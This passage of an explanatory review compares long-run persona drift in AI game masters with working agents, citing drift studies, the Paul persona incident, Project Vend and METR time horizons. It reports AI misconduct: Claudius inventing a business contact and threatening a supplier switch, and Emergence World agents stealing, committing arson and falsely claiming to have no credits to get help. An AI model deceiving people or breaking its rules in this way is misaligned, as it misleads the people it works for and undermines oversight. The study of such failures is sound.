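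Unlike the gradual fading of fictional characters, this drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through a session, and then declined slightly. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the models seem to be reacting to real agent work in general rather than slowly losing their persona. Some may also be imitating Claude, which had carried out the main session. Ding and colleagues didn't test how all 23 models drift in their own sessions.

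Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that coding kept models near the assistant end of their Assistant Axis. *CONTEXTECHO* tested two of the same models and found that Llama 3.3 70B hardly drifted, but Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions. The studies may disagree because Lu and colleagues measured activations inside the model, while *CONTEXTECHO* measured answers to personal questions.

### Compaction and a short reminder

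Coding software shortens long sessions by summarising their older parts, a step called compaction. Compaction had little effect on drift, although it could plausibly have removed the drift along with the text that caused it. Across 169 compactions, the average drift changed by −0.03, within the range that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no effect. They measured only the persona, so the result doesn't show whether a remark about old invoices survives compaction.

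A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model close to the top score, with no measurable decline afterwards. It described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a correctly formatted command. But telling a model that it has no preferences almost gives it the answer to a question about its favourite language. Restating the original instructions worked equally well, so the reminder may simply make models follow instructions more closely.

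### Effects on the work itself

Ding and colleagues also checked whether the models' work changed. In one test, a model without tools had to reply with a single computer command and no introduction or formatting. After the coding session, four Claude models broke this rule more often. Models from other companies mostly obeyed it, but several wrote much longer answers, at least ten times as long in the worst cases. Newer models often followed strict format rules almost perfectly.

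At 25 points, three models had to make the next tool call, such as opening a particular file. They filled in the call's details more accurately after reading the real session than after reading an equally long session about something else. This advantage almost disappeared when the next step belonged to a different task, so it probably came from the file names and error messages in the text, not from the drift. The advantage is also uncertain, because only Kimi K2.6 clearly benefited when the researchers counted missing and unreadable calls as failures.

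*CONTEXTECHO* measures persona and work in the same models, although the persona is the assistant's own, not a fictional character's. It gives little reason to expect that an agent that has started naming favourite languages will write worse code. In a game, Corrow's manner is part of what the player wants, so a similar change would itself be a failure.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

Losing a persona can matter more when users rely on a particular agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the cause of one case. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, replied to an ordinary greeting as though Paul were someone else. It also said it could not send messages on Discord, the chat service its user was writing on.

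The agent had been receiving "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt it to check for tasks. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had made the agent gradually lose its persona. But when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, there were no failures in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident.

The actual cause was the software around the model, which added Paul's persona to the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still read about Paul in the earlier conversation, but it no longer had instructions to be him.

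Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault, with 1 to 15 heartbeats before a human message. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona in the system prompt and in none of 20 with it. One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and more didn't make it more likely. Restoring the persona for the human message prevented the failure in all 20 sessions where he tried it. In five others, the agent first treated Paul as someone else, then spoke as Paul again once the persona returned.

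The conversation could also sustain the persona for a while. When the agent had a lively in-character exchange with a person before the persona disappeared from the system prompt, it didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. In a game service with the same fault, Corrow might stay in character while the player was talking to him, then drop out of character after an automatic message that night had fallen.

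Some failures were hard to see. After the user contradicted it, the agent returned to normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. In a larger repeat, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt. These counts use categories he revised after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

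The instructions disappeared all at once, so this is not persona drift in the usual sense. But it shows that a transcript can be a poor guide to an agent's identity. To find the fault, a developer would have to check what the software sends to the model on each turn.

### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

An earlier case has no known cause this simple. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a model they called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its tools included one for keeping notes.

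On 31 March, Claudius invented a business conversation with a fictional Andon Labs employee called Sarah. The Decoder reports that when a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to change suppliers and later said it had signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it promised to deliver orders in a navy blazer and a red tie. It also repeatedly contacted building security, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*. When it noticed the date, it claimed the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic cautioned against drawing general conclusions from a single episode. Without a controlled repeat, there is no way to tell whether the length of the deployment contributed.

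Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, that bears more directly on memory and rules. The inventory always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius's instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. The stored purchase prices resemble the external state of a game, but the improvement can't be credited to any one factor, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed and staff had grown tired of asking for discounts.

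Claudius still accepted customers' claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, an employee said that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. After a further suggestion, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. An AI game master makes the same kind of mistake when it waives a roll because the player claims to be an imperial scout.

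Adding a second model as a supervisor didn't solve the problem. The AI chief executive reduced discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". This resembles the debates in which Ko and Geiping's models settled into a style of their own.

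### Fifteen days in five small societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a setting between a game and a workplace. It placed ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had jobs, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, and they could run out of energy and die. Their instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four models.

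| Town | Agents alive at the end | Prohibited acts as a share of actions | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 12 |

The third column counts punches, thefts and arson. In most of the confirmed deceptions, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the town's records showed that it had some. Claude's agents had the most confirmed deceptions, but they all lived for 15 days, while Grok's were dead within four. The rate per agent per day was about the same for both.

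The program stored the credits correctly throughout, but it couldn't make the agents describe them truthfully. D&D Agents has the same limitation. The program also enforced only some of the rules. Agents could steal because the prohibition was only a written instruction, but they couldn't vote outside the town hall because the program blocked the attempt.

The researchers also used the records to find errors by the LLM judge that looked for deception. In the mixed town, the judge flagged 28 statements, of which the researchers confirmed 12, rejected 7 and couldn't check 9. Some of the rejected flags were for true reports of theft or arson. Such false alarms would be hard to find when auditing a story without these records.

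Akkil and colleagues also suggest that agents adopt the norms of those around them, because Grok's agents broke the rules on only 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, a large drop. However, the figures come from one run per town, and repeated runs had the same general outcomes but different numbers. The researchers also chose cheaper models, not each company's strongest. The clearest differences between towns emerged within the first week, so the experiment provides more evidence of differences between models than of slow decline.

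### Time horizons in software work

The strongest evidence against predicting failure at work from failure in games comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research. In March 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. METR's original plot showed this task length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would have reached about eight hours by March 2026.

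METR calls this length a time horizon. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* the model's horizon and *β* a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, a standard form of the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

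When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *β* were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would still fail one in eleven tasks that take a person 48 minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the horizon for 99% success would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

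The horizons themselves are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of eight hours could mean anything from about 3.5 to 18. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal proportional increases in horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

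Even 3.5 hours is probably longer than a human game master would need to run 20 turns. GPT-5.2 had failed in most NCP-Bench sessions by turn 20.

### Why both results can be true

Some of the gap arises because GPT-5.2 is older than the models with the longest horizons. Some also comes from the adversarial player, since an agent on a programming task doesn't face someone who invents facts or insists that a failing test has passed.

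The work also preserves its own state. If an agent forgets how the booking website stores prices, it can open the file, and if it guesses wrong, a test may fail. The agent can then correct the mistake before anyone sees the result. Suppose it makes an error on 4% of its steps, and a task takes 500 steps. The chance of making no errors at all is

0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000014

or about one in 700 million. But if the agent finds and repairs 29 of every 30 errors, only about 0.13% of steps leave a lasting one, and the chance of finishing without any is

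(1 − 0.04/30)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51

With these invented numbers, the same rate of mistakes ends nearly every story but still leaves half of all long tasks successful. A game master rarely gets the same chance as a working agent to repair its mistakes.

Differences in scoring widen the gap, because NCP-Bench stops at the first confirmed conflict, while most software tests check only the finished product. If a coding benchmark ended at an agent's first faulty line, horizons would be far shorter. METR also found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic checks.

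Training may matter too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises, works best when a program can check the answer. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America. Models did less well in METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the required standard than models from a year earlier. Whether an innkeeper's change of heart is believable is also a matter of judgement that no program can check.

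### Which failures are likely to carry over

The case for applying findings from games to working agents is strongest when the agents depend on what people tell them and can't undo what they do. A customer-service agent that promises a refund has made a commitment as soon as the customer reads the message. If the terms exist only in the conversation, the agent can't check them by reopening a file or running a test. Claudius was in this position when it accepted the employee's account of the vote. Tests of how models handle players' false claims should be informative about such work, even if the exact rates don't carry over.

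Results from stories are much weaker evidence about how well a model will do at coding with good tests. GPT-4o-mini lasted longer than Kimi-K2.5 and three other newer models in NCP-Bench, but it is very unlikely to be better at programming. Ranking models by how long they last in stories could therefore mislead someone choosing a coding agent.

To measure the transfer directly, researchers could run the same models through a set of games and a set of long work tasks, then compare the rankings. They would learn more by also giving a game master files, automatic checks and the chance to revise each reply, and giving a coding agent a client who makes false claims and sees every step. If the game master then lasted much longer and the coding agent failed much sooner, the difference would come mostly from the working conditions rather than the fiction.
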